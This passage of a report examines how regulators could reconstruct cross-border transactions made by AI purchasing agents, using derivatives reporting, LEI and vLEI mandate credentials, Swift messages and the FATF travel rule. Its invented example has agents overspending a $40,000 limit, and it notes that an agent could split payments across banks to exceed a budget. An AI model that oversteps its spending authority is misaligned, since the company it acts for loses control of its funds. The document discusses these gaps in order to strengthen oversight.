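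Countries implemented the commitment differently. US rules require one side, usually the dealer, to report each trade. The EU has required reports from both sides since February 2014 under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), although a bank now reports for its smaller non-financial customers.

A supervisor can catch mistakes when both parties report the same trade. If a manufacturer reports a copper swap covering 50 tonnes and its bank reports 500, at least one of them is wrong. To detect this, the repository must first find the two reports of the same swap, which is called pairing, and then compare their contents, which is called matching.

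The Unique Transaction Identifier (UTI) is the key used to pair reports. It starts with the 20-character Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) of the organisation that creates it, followed by up to 32 characters which that organisation chooses, for a maximum of 52. Since no two organisations share an LEI, each one only has to avoid reusing its own UTIs, and no central body has to issue them.

The two parties to a trade must not each create a unique transaction identifier (UTI), so regulators agreed on an order of precedence. If a clearing house stands between buyer and seller, it creates the UTI. Otherwise, the trading venue does, if there is one. For a private trade, the local rules or the parties' own agreement determine which party creates it. If the parties can't agree, European rules have them reverse the characters in both their legal entity identifiers (LEIs), and the party whose reversed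 LEI comes first in alphanumeric order creates the UTI. The creator must then send the UTI to the other side in time for its report.

A buyer's agent and a seller's agent could adopt this procedure almost unchanged. For example, the seller's agent could create the number, and the buyer's agent would copy it into its log, the payment order and the freight booking. Everyone would then have one number to search for, whereas the US daisy chain uses a new number at each hand-over. But the procedure fails completely for any party that never receives the number.

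### How often the two reports agree

FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* reports that repositories had properly matched only 40% of reported swaps, according to figures ESMA released in the early years of EMIR after a freedom of information request. The unmatched reports may still have been accurate, because two honest firms can round a price differently or describe the same index in different words. But a supervisor adding up exposures may count one contract twice if its reports aren't matched.

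The EU's Refit reform overhauled EMIR reporting in April 2024 and adopted the global UTI format. ESMA had stressed beforehand that both parties should use the same UTI, according to a blog post by Finberg (2025) for the data company S&P Global. A-Team Insight puts trade-level discrepancies at 33.91% at the outset and attributes them to difficulties with both pairing and matching. That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 40%. Rejections of individual fields fell over the first year from about 20% to between 1% and 2.5%. ESMA's *Report on quality and use of data 2025* (2026) also finds that quality has improved significantly on most measures since the reform.

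EMIR reporting still takes a lot of work. ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data webinar* (2026) counts 13.8 billion reported life cycle events, such as the opening, amendment or end of a contract. The name of the underlying index, which firms type as free text, causes so much trouble that ESMA plans to ease its treatment in reconciliation. Much of what purchasing agents exchange is also free text, so their logs would be hard to compare unless the agents also recorded quantities, prices and limits in fixed fields.

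### Why nobody sees the whole market

Suppose the Dutch manufacturer agrees its copper swap with a bank in New York. The manufacturer reports to a repository in the EU, and the bank reports to one in the United States. Both reports can carry the same UTI, but neither repository receives the other's report, so neither can pair them. If the tonnages differ, nobody will notice until a supervisor obtains both reports.

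Six competing repositories had registered in the EU by the time reporting began, so even supervisors there initially had to combine data from several places. Reports also differ in content between jurisdictions. EU reports have had 203 fields since the 2024 reform, while the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main US swaps regulator, requires roughly 130. International bodies published guidance on the unique transaction identifier (UTI) in 2017, but it became compulsory only in December 2022 for CFTC reports, in April 2024 in the EU and in September 2024 in the UK, 15 years after the G20 summit in Pittsburgh.

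In some countries, secrecy laws barred banks from naming their customers to a foreign repository, so banks reported those trades with the names masked. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20, called on its members to remove such barriers by mid-2018. Its 2014 study had found that combining the world's repository data would require common identifiers and changes to the law, but governments never built the combined system.

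European law also restricted access. A foreign authority whose country had its own repositories could read EU repository data directly only under an international agreement with the EU. A 2019 amendment added another way to get access, which requires the European Commission to decide first that the foreign country protects the data and gives EU authorities equivalent access.

The collapse of Archegos, a US investment firm, in March 2021 showed how costly partial information can be. The firm had built huge positions in a few shares through swaps with several banks, each of which saw mainly its own contracts. The banks lost more than $10 billion. US rules did not require reports of such swaps until November 2021. A 2022 ESMA analysis found that European reports, which covered some of the contracts, could have been used to track the growing exposure.

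### The indemnification dispute

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which set up US swap reporting, accidentally created a barrier to cross-border data sharing that was especially hard to remove. It allowed repositories to share data with a foreign authority only if the authority agreed in writing to keep the data confidential and to indemnify the repository and the US regulator for any expenses from litigation over the data.

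If a US repository had given the Dutch central bank a list of a hedge fund's swaps, the list had leaked, and the fund had sued the repository in New York, the Dutch central bank would have had to cover the repository's costs, with no upper limit.

The clause was understandable, because repositories hold valuable trading secrets and have good reason to refuse requests if the law exposes them to lawsuits. But many public authorities have no legal power to accept unlimited liability. The SEC told Congress in March 2012 that it could not lawfully make such a promise itself, and recommended dropping the requirement. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, which operated the largest repository, warned that other countries would respond by building their own repositories, which would scatter the data further.

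In October 2012, the CFTC tried to limit the effect of the indemnity requirement by saying that a foreign authority need not indemnify anyone for data that firms had reported under that authority's own law, to a repository it also regulated. This helped with repositories registered in two countries, but not when a European supervisor wanted to see trades that two American firms had made on a European bank's debt, because those trades were reportable only in the United States.

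The House of Representatives voted 420 to 2 in June 2013 to repeal the clause, but the bill went no further. Congress repealed it in December 2015, in a law that mainly funded roads, but kept the confidentiality condition. The agencies still had to write procedures for access, which the SEC did in 2016 and the CFTC in 2018.

A clause on who pays for lawsuits obstructed supervisors' access to the data for more than five years, even though governments had already agreed that supervisors needed it. An agreement to share AI agents' logs would face the same question, since the logs may contain a supplier's prices or a customer's instructions. Limiting the repository's liability in law would be safer than asking foreign supervisors to promise to cover the cost of lawsuits, which they can't do.

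### Will the algorithm fields survive?

European firms complain that they report the same derivative several times under different rules. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) estimates that firms spend between €1 billion and €4.2 billion a year on reporting under MiFIR, EMIR and a third regime for securities lending and similar deals. The range is wide because ESMA extrapolated from a survey of 30 organisations. The public authorities that answered a parallel survey spend about €19 million a year in total.

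ESMA wants a single framework in which firms report each transaction once. It expects the framework to cut firms' running costs by 22% to 24% and to be ready in the second half of 2031 if lawmakers finish their part by mid-2028. The framework will probably keep the algorithm fields, 57 and 59. ESMA did not include them in its list of optional MiFIR fields that supervisors should stop prioritising, and it promises to preserve information that supervisors use. But it has not yet decided what the new template will contain.

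Two-sided reporting is at more risk. ESMA rejects a full move to one-sided reports because supervisors would lose an independent account of each trade, but it proposes that a financial firm report for both sides whenever its customer is a non-financial company of any size. Such companies make up about 55% of those with a duty to report but account for less than 10% of trades, so many would save money and supervisors would lose little. For those trades, though, a single firm would write both accounts, so if a bank recorded 500 tonnes of copper instead of 50, its two reports would still agree. The same arrangement between purchasing agents would hide the dispute over 333 and 400 parts.

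The UK has already decided to cut its transaction report from 65 fields to 52 from 3 April 2028, under the FCA's *PS26/15* (2026). The change is expected to save firms more than £100 million a year. The algorithm fields remain, renumbered as 51 and 52. The FCA considered a single template for all the regimes, as ESMA now proposes, but concluded that the cost and disruption would outweigh the benefits, according to Mondaq's *Horizon scan improvements to the UK transaction reporting regime*.

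The UK fields will cover fewer trades, though, because the FCA is removing foreign-exchange derivatives from these reports, which spares more than 400 firms the expense. Firms will still report the contracts under the UK version of EMIR, but EMIR reports have no field for an algorithm. From April 2028, a UK supervisor looking at a currency swap chosen by an AI agent will be able to find both parties and the UTI, but will have to ask the firm whether software made the decision.

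## The Legal Entity Identifier and credentials for agents

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), the organisation code used in European transaction reports, could show which company an AI agent acts for. The foundation that manages the LEI system has published a proposal for signed credentials that would link the code to an officer of the company, and the officer to an agent with a spending limit. For the invented purchase, these credentials would document the delegation chain behind the $40,000 limit, but they would not necessarily show which copy of the purchasing agent placed the order.

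### Why regulators wanted one code

Lehman Brothers consisted of nearly 3,000 companies in about 50 countries when it failed in 2008. Other banks had recorded these companies under inconsistently spelled names, or under codes that only one bank or data vendor used. To add up what Lehman owed it, a bank had to work out which of its records referred to the same company. A supervisor combining several banks' files had to do this for each bank.

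In 2011 the G20 asked the Financial Stability Board to lead work on a common code, and endorsed the board's plan in June 2012. The International Organization for Standardization published the code's format, ISO 17442, the same year.

The *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework Glossary* (2026), from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), describes the roles in the LEI system. LEI issuers check a company's details and register its code. GLEIF, a non-profit organisation in Basel that the Financial Stability Board founded in 2014, accredits the issuers and keeps a database of all current and past records, which anyone can search for free. The Regulatory Oversight Committee, made up of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions, oversees the system.

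### Checking a code by hand

GLEIF's own LEI is 506700GE1G29325QX363. The first four characters, 5067, identify the issuer that allocated the code. The next 14 identify the organisation and contain no information about its country or business. The last two, 63, are check digits, which let a computer catch typing errors.

To check the code, replace each letter with a number, from 10 for A to 35 for Z. Here G becomes 16, E becomes 14, Q becomes 26 and X becomes 33, which gives:

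5067001614116293252633363

The code is well formed if dividing this number by 97 leaves a remainder of 1. The division is easier in pieces:

1. The first nine digits, 506700161, leave a remainder of 0.
2. The next nine, 411629325, leave 28.
3. Putting 28 in front of the last seven digits gives 282633363, which leaves 1.

The code passes, but if someone mistyped the final 3 as a 4, the remainder would be 2 and a computer would reject it. The rule doesn't protect against fraud, because anyone can invent 18 characters and calculate their check digits. A supplier's agent has to look up the code to find out whether it was issued and to whom.

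### What the records leave out

Organisations had obtained more than 2.5 million LEIs by the end of 2024. Holders include most large participants in regulated financial markets but only a small share of the world's businesses. Reporting rules for securities and derivatives created most of the demand, and a small firm that trades neither has little reason to pay for a code. In the invented purchase, the three banks almost certainly have LEIs, and the Dutch manufacturer needs one if it trades copper swaps. The Singapore supplier and the Indian freight firm may not have one.

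The holder of an LEI must confirm its details and pay a fee every year, or the record lapses. In recent years, roughly a third or more of the records have been lapsed. A lapsed code still belongs to the same company, so it is still useful for linking old transactions. It is weaker evidence of the company's current status, because nobody has recently checked the company's address or whether it still exists.

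Since 2017 the records have also included some ownership information. A company reports the parent that includes it in consolidated accounts, and the ultimate parent at the top of the group. A shareholder with 40% may not appear, and if the owner is a person, the company can report that without giving a name. If one person secretly owned both the manufacturer and the supplier, and used the purchase of parts to move money to Singapore, the LEI records would show two unrelated companies.

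People can have an LEI only when they act in a business capacity, according to GLEIF's glossary. A sole trader qualifies, but a consumer with a shopping agent does not, and neither does a finance chief acting for a company that has its own LEI. An audit trail that identifies parties only by their LEIs therefore shows the company but not the person who authorized the agent.

### From the foundation to the officer

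LEIs are public, so a thief's agent could put the manufacturer's code on an order. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a digital credential meant to prevent this. It contains the LEI, and its holder can prove possession of it by signing with a private key. Four parties form a chain:

- GLEIF examines organisations that want to issue vLEIs, and gives a credential to those that qualify. It re-examines them every year.
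- A qualified issuer looks up the company's LEI in GLEIF's database, verifies the identity of the company's representatives and issues the company's credential.
- The company instructs the issuer to give credentials to its officers, such as the finance chief. It can issue credentials for less formal roles, such as project manager, by itself.
- The officer signs documents or grants authority on the company's behalf.

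The identity checks can include a live video meeting that all the parties attend, in which the person must respond to a challenge message. This makes it harder for someone with stolen documents to obtain an officer's credential.

Each credential refers to the one above it by hash. A supplier's software can therefore start from the finance chief's credential and follow the references up to the company, the issuer and GLEIF, checking a signature at each step. The supplier still has to trust GLEIF and its method of choosing issuers.

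Every participant also has a key event log, a signed history of the keys it has used. If the finance chief replaces a key in 2027, an investigator in 2030 can still determine which key was valid when the chief signed a mandate in 2026.

An issuer revokes a credential by adding a signed entry to a log of credentials issued and revoked. Servers called witnesses hold copies of the log, which anyone relying on the credential is supposed to check. Suppose the finance chief resigns on Friday. A representative of the company tells the issuer, which records the revocation, and a bank that checks on Monday will reject the chief's signature. If the representative forgets, the credential stays valid. Credentials can also be revoked if the company's LEI loses its good standing, so an unpaid renewal fee could leave the company's officers unable to sign.

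Revocation does not erase the earlier entries. If somebody had kept the log, a supervisor could still see that the finance chief held the role when the agent received its mandate.

### A mandate for a treasury agent

GLEIF's working paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (September 2026) proposes adding agents to the bottom of this chain through an Agent Mandate Credential. The paper expressly does not state GLEIF's official position, and nobody has yet defined the credential's exact format.

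In the paper's main example, a company's finance chief authorises an agent in the treasury department to move money between currencies. The credential records the permitted actions and counterparties, the limit on each transaction and how long the credential is valid. The agent has its own cryptographic identifier, and the finance chief's key event log records that the chief delegated it. When the agent finds a transfer worth making, it sends the payment provider an instruction and the whole chain of credentials.

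Suppose the finance chief allows transfers of up to €2 million between the company's own accounts until 31 December. The provider would make these checks before it paid.

| Check | What the provider looks for | A case it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Valid signatures from GLEIF down to the agent | A mandate from an employee with no role credential |
| Permitted action | A transfer between the company's own accounts | A payment to a supplier |
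| Limit | An amount of €2 million or less | A transfer of €2.4 million |
| Expiry | A date no later than 31 December | A transfer on 2 January |
| Revocation | No revocation entry for any credential in the chain | A transfer an hour after the chief withdrew the mandate |

The agent never receives the company's banking password. It proves that it is authorized to request the payment, and the provider uses its own access to the payment system to carry it out. Many banks' terms forbid customers from sharing passwords, so this arrangement would remove a legal obstacle as well as a security risk.

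In the invented purchase, the manufacturer's bank would have refused the $48,000 payment because it exceeded the $40,000 limit. If a manager had really raised the limit, the agent would have needed a new mandate first, and the change would have left a signed record. But the bank would have refused only after the agents had agreed on 400 parts. To catch the problem earlier, the supplier's agent would have to check the mandate before accepting the order, which the proposed chain also allows.

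The credential would be less useful against a thief who had copied the agent's key. Any order the thief placed within the limit would pass every check until the manufacturer noticed and revoked the mandate.

A valid mandate also does not mean that a payment should go ahead, since the authorities may have added the recipient to a sanctions list that morning. GLEIF's paper therefore separates the credential, which holds fairly stable facts about authority, from a policy engine, software that checks current conditions at the moment of payment. The paper considers five possible operators for the engine: the company's bank, the payment network, a provider of identity services such as GLEIF, a payments start-up, or the company itself. A supervisor would want to know who operated it, because the operator would hold the record of why a payment went through.

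A limit on total spending is harder to enforce than a limit on each payment. If the $40,000 were a monthly budget and the agent used two banks, each bank could approve a $30,000 payment without seeing the other payment. The credential would be genuine and each payment within the limit, but the agent would have spent $60,000. To prevent this, someone has to keep a shared count of the agent's spending, and the paper points out that no single intermediary does so on open payment networks.

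### What the proposal has not solved

Large tasks often pass through several agents. The treasury agent might ask another agent to compare exchange rates and a third to send the payment. The GLEIF paper leaves open whether the treasury agent could pass on part of its mandate or whether a human would have to issue a separate credential to every agent. If agents can delegate, the limits on the mandate must stay the same or tighten at each step, and the payment provider has more credentials to check. If only humans can delegate, an officer might have to approve hundreds of short-lived agents a day, and would probably stop reading what they approved. The paper's planned pilot for supplier payments avoids the problem by excluding chains of agents.

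Revocation data can also be out of date. Looking up the latest entries takes time, so a busy provider would keep a local copy. If it refreshed the copy every ten minutes, a company could withdraw a mandate at 10:01 and the provider could keep accepting the agent's payments until 10:10. An agent could make thousands of payments in that time, where a person might make one. Nobody has settled how old the copy may be or who pays for losses that occur before it is refreshed.

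By the paper's estimate, a provider can check a chain of four credentials in roughly a millisecond with a fresh local copy, but needs several seconds if it has to fetch everything from the witnesses. For 28 million consumer payments a day, using local copies would take less than one server working all day, while fetching everything would take thousands of servers. The paper's estimate for real systems is between the two, at tens to low hundreds of servers.

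The paper is less convincing on very small payments. It gives the example of a million agents each making 10,000 payments a day, and suggests that checking a payment could cost as much as the payment is worth. If a check occupied a $10-a-day server for five seconds, it would cost about 0.06 cents, while the average x402 payment cited in the paper is 39 cents. The claim would hold only for payments of about 0.06 cents or less, or if witness operators charged for each lookup. For most payments, delay seems a bigger obstacle than expense.

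The hardest part of reconstructing a transaction is proving that the agent that acted was the one the officer authorised. A signature made with the agent's key does not show which model was running, what instructions it had, or whether a supplier had changed either since the officer signed the mandate.

One partial answer is a signed statement that records the hash of the running software's program files and where the software ran. A cloud provider could sign it, but would first have to qualify as a vLEI issuer. The company that uses the agent could sign it instead, which the paper describes as the most realistic short-term option. The statement would then be only one party's account, like the company's own logs.

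Terminal 3, a security company that contributed to the paper, instead keeps the agent's keys in protected hardware and treats the AI model as untrusted. The model can propose a payment, but separate software checks the rules, signs the payment and writes the log. Replacing the model would therefore not get a payment past the limit. The log would show what the agent did, though not necessarily why the model proposed it.

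The paper also calls for a standard record of what a provider checked, when, and under which conditions. This may be its most useful suggestion for supervisors. If a bank accepted a revoked mandate, they could use the record to tell whether the bank skipped the check or relied on a copy that was nine minutes old.

### Identify the agent or its authority?

Alan Chan and colleagues argued in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that every running copy of an agent should have its own lasting identifier. A counterparty could use this agent instance identifier to look up information about the copy it was dealing with, and an investigator could use it to connect that copy's actions across several companies. According to GLEIF's summary, a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, also calls for agents to have identities separate from those of their users and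 devices.

The GLEIF paper argues that, for now, it may be enough to prove who controls an agent, what it may do and when that authority expires. Agreeing on what makes an agent the same agent from one day to the next could take years, because it combines a model, instructions, tools and data, any of which may change, and it may create other agents that exist for a few seconds. A bank can decide whether to pay based on proof of authority, just as it can accept a company's payment order without knowing which computer produced it.

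GLEIF has an interest in this answer because its purpose is to promote the use of the LEI and vLEI, and LEI fees fund most of its work. In *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*, its chief executive, Kech (2026), urges companies to put organisational identity in place now because methods for identifying the models themselves are not yet in production. The working paper's other contributors include people from companies whose products it presents as examples. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but a supervisor has different needs from a bank. If one of fifty copies misread a price, proof that all fifty had authority to buy would not help a supervisor find the copy that made the mistake.

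The proposed mandate is issued to a cryptographic identifier, which would serve as an agent instance identifier if each of the fifty copies had its own key and identifier, but would identify only the group if all fifty shared a key. Requiring a separate key for each copy would give supervisors much of what Chan and colleagues want, without anyone having to define an agent's identity for all purposes. But companies would have to issue and revoke more credentials, and managing credentials is already one of the proposal's weak points.

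### A draft that uses both

*AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)* (Hood, 2026) combines an identifier for the agent with proof of authority. The Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP) is Hood's proposed set of rules for communication between agents. The document is an internet draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF. The IETF has not endorsed it, and it expires on 3 May 2027 unless Hood renews it.

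Each agent would have an identity document with its own ID and its owner's LEI. A company receiving a request could choose among three levels of checking:

1. It relies on its own earlier checks of the customer.
2. It looks up the LEI in GLEIF's database, which confirms that the named owner exists.
3. It verifies the vLEI chain, which can also show which officer authorised the agent.

At the most thorough level, the company confirms that the authorisation names this agent's ID, that the LEI in the credentials matches the agent's owner, that the request is within the stated limits and that nobody has revoked any credential in the chain. Hood requires checking the current revocation status instead of relying on an earlier result. This is stricter than using local copies, as GLEIF's paper expects busy providers to do, and it would be slower.

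If the log is unreachable, the result is "indeterminate". The company's policy may be to accept the request anyway, but it must record that it did so. An investigator could then tell a successful check from one that never finished, which many ordinary logs do not allow.

In one example, the draft gives an invented "Acme Bank" the code 5493001KJTIIGC8Y1R12, which passes the modulo-97 rule. Software that tested only the check digits would accept it.

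The draft also seems to be mistaken about the system it builds on. It relies on an "authorization" credential with which an officer approves a particular agent, but in GLEIF's glossary, a company's representative uses a credential of that name to have role credentials issued or revoked. Hood says that the draft changes nothing in GLEIF's framework and invites GLEIF to comment. Unless the framework changes, the draft will probably need a new type of credential, such as the proposed Agent Mandate Credential.

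### What Project Aperta tested

There is less evidence that the vLEI works across borders than Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* suggests. The article describes Project Aperta, a trial run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The project's final report, BIS's *Enabling cross-border interconnectivity through open finance interoperability* (2026), doesn't mention the vLEI, and GLEIF's own announcement of the results (2026) refers only to LEIs.

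Aperta concerned open finance, in which customers can let other firms read their bank data or start payments from their accounts. Data formats for open finance differ by country. The BIS and its partners built a prototype that linked the systems of Brazil, Hong Kong, India, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In one test case, a small company opened a bank account abroad by having its home bank send the company's records. The other test case followed a trade from the contract to the payment order.

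The LEI had a modest role as a field in the company's data and as one of the possible identifiers for registering participants in a shared directory. Participants proved their identity with conventional digital certificates, similar to those that secure websites.

Testers from 21 organisations tried the prototype with invented data and mock banks. It translated records between the five countries' formats and routed them to the right institution, so BIS concludes that such links are technically feasible. Using real data would require changes to the law, including rules on liability and on cooperation between supervisors. The trial did not involve AI agents making purchases.

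Aperta's design for audit trails is more relevant to agents than its use of the LEI. A central hub records who joined the network, which certificates they used and when it translated a message, but it does not keep the customer's financial data longer than necessary. The customer's consent never passes through the hub and stays with the firms at home. A supervisor could use the hub's log to see which institutions exchanged data, then ask them for the contents and the consent. The BIS wants supervisors to reconstruct cross-border flows this way without collecting all the business data in one place. The tests covered the directory, the translation and the two business cases, but not whether a supervisor could reconstruct a transaction.

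## Swift payment messages and the travel rule

Swift, like the hub in Project Aperta, passes messages between financial institutions without holding their customers' money. It is a cooperative based in Belgium, and FF News reports that its network includes 11,500 institutions. A Swift payment message is a request to the receiving bank, and the money moves only when a bank changes the balances on its own books.

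Suppose the Dutch and Singapore banks in the invented purchase both keep dollar accounts at the correspondent bank in New York. The Dutch bank sends a message asking the New York bank to pay the Singapore bank $48,000, and the New York bank moves that sum from the Dutch bank's account to the Singapore bank's. If the Dutch bank's account were short of dollars, the New York bank could refuse to pay, even though the message had arrived intact. A supervisor therefore needs the account entries as well as the messages to establish that the money moved.

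Swift payment messages are the most standardised records of the purchase. They identify the payer and the payee in fixed fields and carry the same reference from bank to bank. But the messages between banks have no agreed field for the AI agent that ordered the payment or for its mandate.

### One payment, message by message

In November 2025 Swift completed its move to ISO 20022, an international standard for financial messages, for cross-border payment instructions. The standard uses the word "agent" for a bank, so the "debtor agent" is the payer's bank and has nothing to do with software. The $48,000 would travel in four steps:

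1. The purchasing agent sends the Dutch bank a pain.001, which is a customer's request for a transfer. It might use the bank's own online interface instead.
2. The Dutch bank makes its checks and sends the New York bank a pacs.008, the message that banks use to pass on a customer's payment.
3. The New York bank makes its own checks, moves the dollars between the two banks' accounts and sends a new pacs.008 to Singapore.
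4. The Singapore bank credits the supplier and can notify it with a camt.054.

The table shows the main fields of the pacs.008. It follows the technical annex to BIS's *Harmonised ISO 20022 data requirements for enhancing cross-border payments* (2026), in which a committee of central banks sets out what cross-border messages should contain.

| Field | Entry for the invented purchase | Status in the committee's model |
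|---|---|---|
| UETR | 7c1f9a52-3e0b-4d86-9b2f-5a6e8c01d347 | Required |
| End-to-end identification | PO-2291, the purchase order number | Required |
| Debtor (payer) | Dutch manufacturer, with its address | Required |
| Creditor (payee) | Singapore supplier, with its address | Required |
| LEI of each company | Manufacturer's LEI, and the supplier's if it has one | Recommended |
| Ultimate debtor and ultimate creditor | Blank | Optional |
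| Initiating party | Blank, or the manufacturer | Optional |
| Purpose | GDDS, the code for a purchase or sale of goods | Recommended |
| Remittance information | Supplier's invoice number | Optional |

The ultimate parties matter when one company pays or collects for another. If a treasury company pays all the bills of the manufacturer's group, the treasury company is the debtor and the manufacturer is the ultimate debtor. Citi's *ISO 20022* defines the initiating party as either the debtor or a party that starts the transfer on the debtor's behalf, such as a payroll firm. Senders can leave these fields blank, but under the model, a bank that receives completed fields must pass them on unchanged.

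The end-to-end identification can link the payment to the trade records because the manufacturer chooses it. The older MT103 message had only one identification field, according to BNY, whereas the pacs.008 has six, so a sender no longer has to choose between the bank's reference and its own.

A supervisor can't count on finding the recommended fields filled in, because aligning with the model is voluntary. BIS asks payment systems to do so by the end of 2027. A payment that departs from the model may be slower, but banks won't reject it for that reason. In a 2025 survey of central banks and other authorities, 13% of real-time gross settlement systems, which mostly handle large payments, and 19% of fast payment systems were already aligned.

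### Who can track a payment

The unique end-to-end transaction reference (UETR) has 32 letters and digits and four hyphens. Software generates it at random from so many possibilities that two payments should never share one. The first bank usually creates it, though a company's own payment software can too. Swift has required it on customer and interbank payments since November 2018.

Banks along the route report to Swift's Tracker, an online database, when they pass a payment on, reject it or credit the payee. The Tracker files each report under the payment's UETR. If the supplier complains that the money hasn't arrived, the Dutch bank can look up whether the New York bank is still holding it, perhaps for a sanctions check.

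A bank can look up payments that it sent, received or passed on, but not those between other banks. Some banks share the tracking data with their customers. The central banks that oversee Swift, led by the National Bank of Belgium, monitor its security and reliability rather than individual payments, so a supervisor who wants to trace a payment normally has to ask one of the banks that handled it.

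De Nederlandsche Bank can ask the Dutch bank for the payment's tracking history, which may show when the money reached New York and Singapore. The details of the sanctions check done in New York would still be held there. Swift also stores the messages themselves for some months, and US authorities can obtain some of them under an agreement with the EU.

The UETR follows a payment only as long as each bank passes on the same payment. Suppose the manufacturer pays a payments company in Amsterdam, which pays the supplier from its own account the next day. The two transfers have different UETRs, and the payments company's books may be the only record connecting them.

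Tracking also does little to help stop a payment. According to Swift, 75% of payments reach the payee's bank within ten minutes. By the time anyone at the manufacturer noticed the extra $8,000, the supplier would probably have the money. The Dutch bank could send a cancellation request, but the Singapore bank would normally want the supplier's consent before returning anything. The request would refer to the original UETR, so a supervisor who had that UETR could also find the dispute.

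### How cover payments hid the customer

Banks can also send the $48,000 by the cover method. The Dutch bank sends the customer's payment message directly to the Singapore bank and separately asks the New York bank to move the dollars that cover it. The Singapore bank therefore learns of the payment without waiting for the New York bank to pass the message on.

Before November 2009, the request to New York was an MT 202, the format that banks used for payments between themselves. It contained the banks' names, the amount and a reference, but nothing about the manufacturer or the supplier. The New York bank couldn't tell a payment for machine parts from one bank settling a currency trade with another. It could check the two banks against US sanctions lists, but not their customers.

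Some banks exploited the gap. In August 2010, Barclays agreed to forfeit $298 million over payments for customers in countries under US sanctions, including Iran and Sudan. US prosecutors said Barclays deliberately used cover payments, among other methods, because they were less transparent. The message sent to a bank in New York could be accurate in every field and still omit an Iranian customer's name.

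Swift introduced the MT 202 COV message on 21 November 2009. It added the payer and payee from the customer's payment to the request for cover. Its ISO 20022 successor, a form of the pacs.009, holds these details in a block called Underlying Customer Credit Transfer.

The new message works only if the sender uses it. If the Dutch bank sent the ordinary interbank version for a customer's payment, the New York bank would see only what it saw before 2009. A supervisor could discover the omission by comparing that message with the one in Singapore, which requires getting records from two countries.

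A settlement record can also hide the transactions behind it when firms offset their debts. Suppose customers of a Dutch payments company have sent $500,000 to customers of a Singapore one, and $475,000 has gone the other way. The companies can settle with a single transfer of $25,000. The *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation* from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, allows such a transfer to omit customers' details as long as the firms send them with each underlying payment. It also tells supervisors to look at the substance of payments as well as the message format. A platform that paid suppliers on behalf of thousands of AI agents and settled once a day would leave the same kind of bank record, and the individual purchases would appear only in the records of the platform and its counterparts.

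### What has to travel with the money

FATF's Recommendation 16 requires financial institutions to send information about the payer and the payee along with a payment, which is why it is called the travel rule. FATF adopted the first version in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. FATF cannot make law, so countries write its standards into their own laws and assess each other's compliance.

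FATF revised the rule in June 2025, and the deadline for the changes is the end of 2030 (FATF 2025). CGAP's *The FATF’s Revised Travel Rule* points out that FATF's changes usually take effect immediately. FATF consulted on the draft guidance from June to August (FATF 2026), and BIS expected the final version by the end of 2026.

For cross-border transfers above a threshold that countries can set no higher than $1,000 or €1,000, the message must contain:

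- the names and account numbers of both sides
- the payer's address, and the payee's country and town
- the payer's date of birth, if the payer is a person
- an identifier for each company that has one, such as an LEI, a bank-style business code or an official registration number

The payer's bank has to verify the payer's details, and banks in the middle must pass everything on unchanged. The banks at both ends have to keep records for at least five years. These duties don't apply to Swift, because FATF's definition of a financial institution excludes firms that only provide messaging.

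The revision also requires the payee's bank to look for signs that a payment has gone to the wrong recipient, for example by comparing the payee's name with the account number. If a thief had put a different account number on the supplier's invoice, this check could expose the fraud. It would not catch the extra $8,000, because the money went to the right company.

For the hypothetical $48,000 purchase, the rule requires a record of the manufacturer and the supplier but not the purchasing agent. The draft guidance treats an instruction that a third party conveys with the payer's authorisation as the payer's own. This suits an investigator who wants to know whose money moved, but a supervisor needs to know whether the payer authorised the full amount, which cannot be determined from the required information.

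The trail can also break between two payments that both comply. If the manufacturer loads a digital wallet in January and its agent pays a supplier from the balance in March, the guidance treats these as separate payment chains, so the second payment does not have to carry information from the first. Card purchases are exempt from most of the rule and have to carry only the card number, so the rule adds little to the record when a consumer's shopping agent pays by card.

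In 2019 FATF extended the rule to firms that exchange, transfer or hold crypto-assets for customers. These firms can send customers' details to each other through a separate secure channel instead of including them in the blockchain transfer. A supervisor then needs both records and an identifier that links them. Because the rule places its duties on these firms, it does not cover a direct transfer between two wallets whose owners hold their own keys. Agents that pay in stablecoins can use such transfers.

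More countries have passed the crypto version of the rule than have enforced it. FATF (2026) reported in July that 83% of surveyed jurisdictions had passed the necessary legislation, up from 73% a year earlier. *FATF Finds Travel Rule Enforcement Lagging in 2026 VASP Update* (Richard M., 2026) adds that 55 of the 91 jurisdictions with such laws have never issued a finding or taken action against a firm. The other 36 have, so the article's conclusion that almost none police the rule is overstated.

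The 91 jurisdictions are only 62% of the 147 that FATF surveyed, so the 83% figure must exclude some, probably those that ban crypto firms. For bank payments, it is too early to measure compliance with the 2025 revision, because FATF did not publish its assessment method until October 2025.

### Could a message identify the AI agent?

An IMF note on AI agents in payments treats forming an intention to pay, authorising the payment and settling it as separate steps, and lists the traceability of authorisation among the risks. Interbank messages record settlement in detail, but the BIS model for a customer's payment has no field meant for an AI agent or for a mandate showing the agent's limits. A determined sender could still fit both into other fields.

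The model marks Mandate Related Information "not to be included" in cross-border messages. This field has the most promising name in the model, but in banking a mandate often means a customer's standing permission for a series of payments. The model also excludes Supplementary Data, where groups of users could otherwise add their own fields. It allows an optional Payment Signature but doesn't specify who should sign or what the signature should prove.

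The initiating party field holds the name, address and identifiers of a person or an organisation. The manufacturer could add its agent instance identifier there, because the model allows up to two identifiers of other kinds if the sender states which scheme they belong to. But there is no agreed scheme for agents, so the banks would pass on the value without knowing what it meant. Agreeing on a scheme would be easier than adding a field to every bank's systems. Even then, the field is meant for legal parties, and a reader might mistake the software for a company that could be sued.

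Another workaround is to put a SHA-256 hash of the mandate in the remittance information, which can hold 140 characters of free text. The hash takes up 64 characters, which leaves room for the invoice number. All three banks would then have a copy of the hash, and a supervisor could check it against any mandate the manufacturer produced later.

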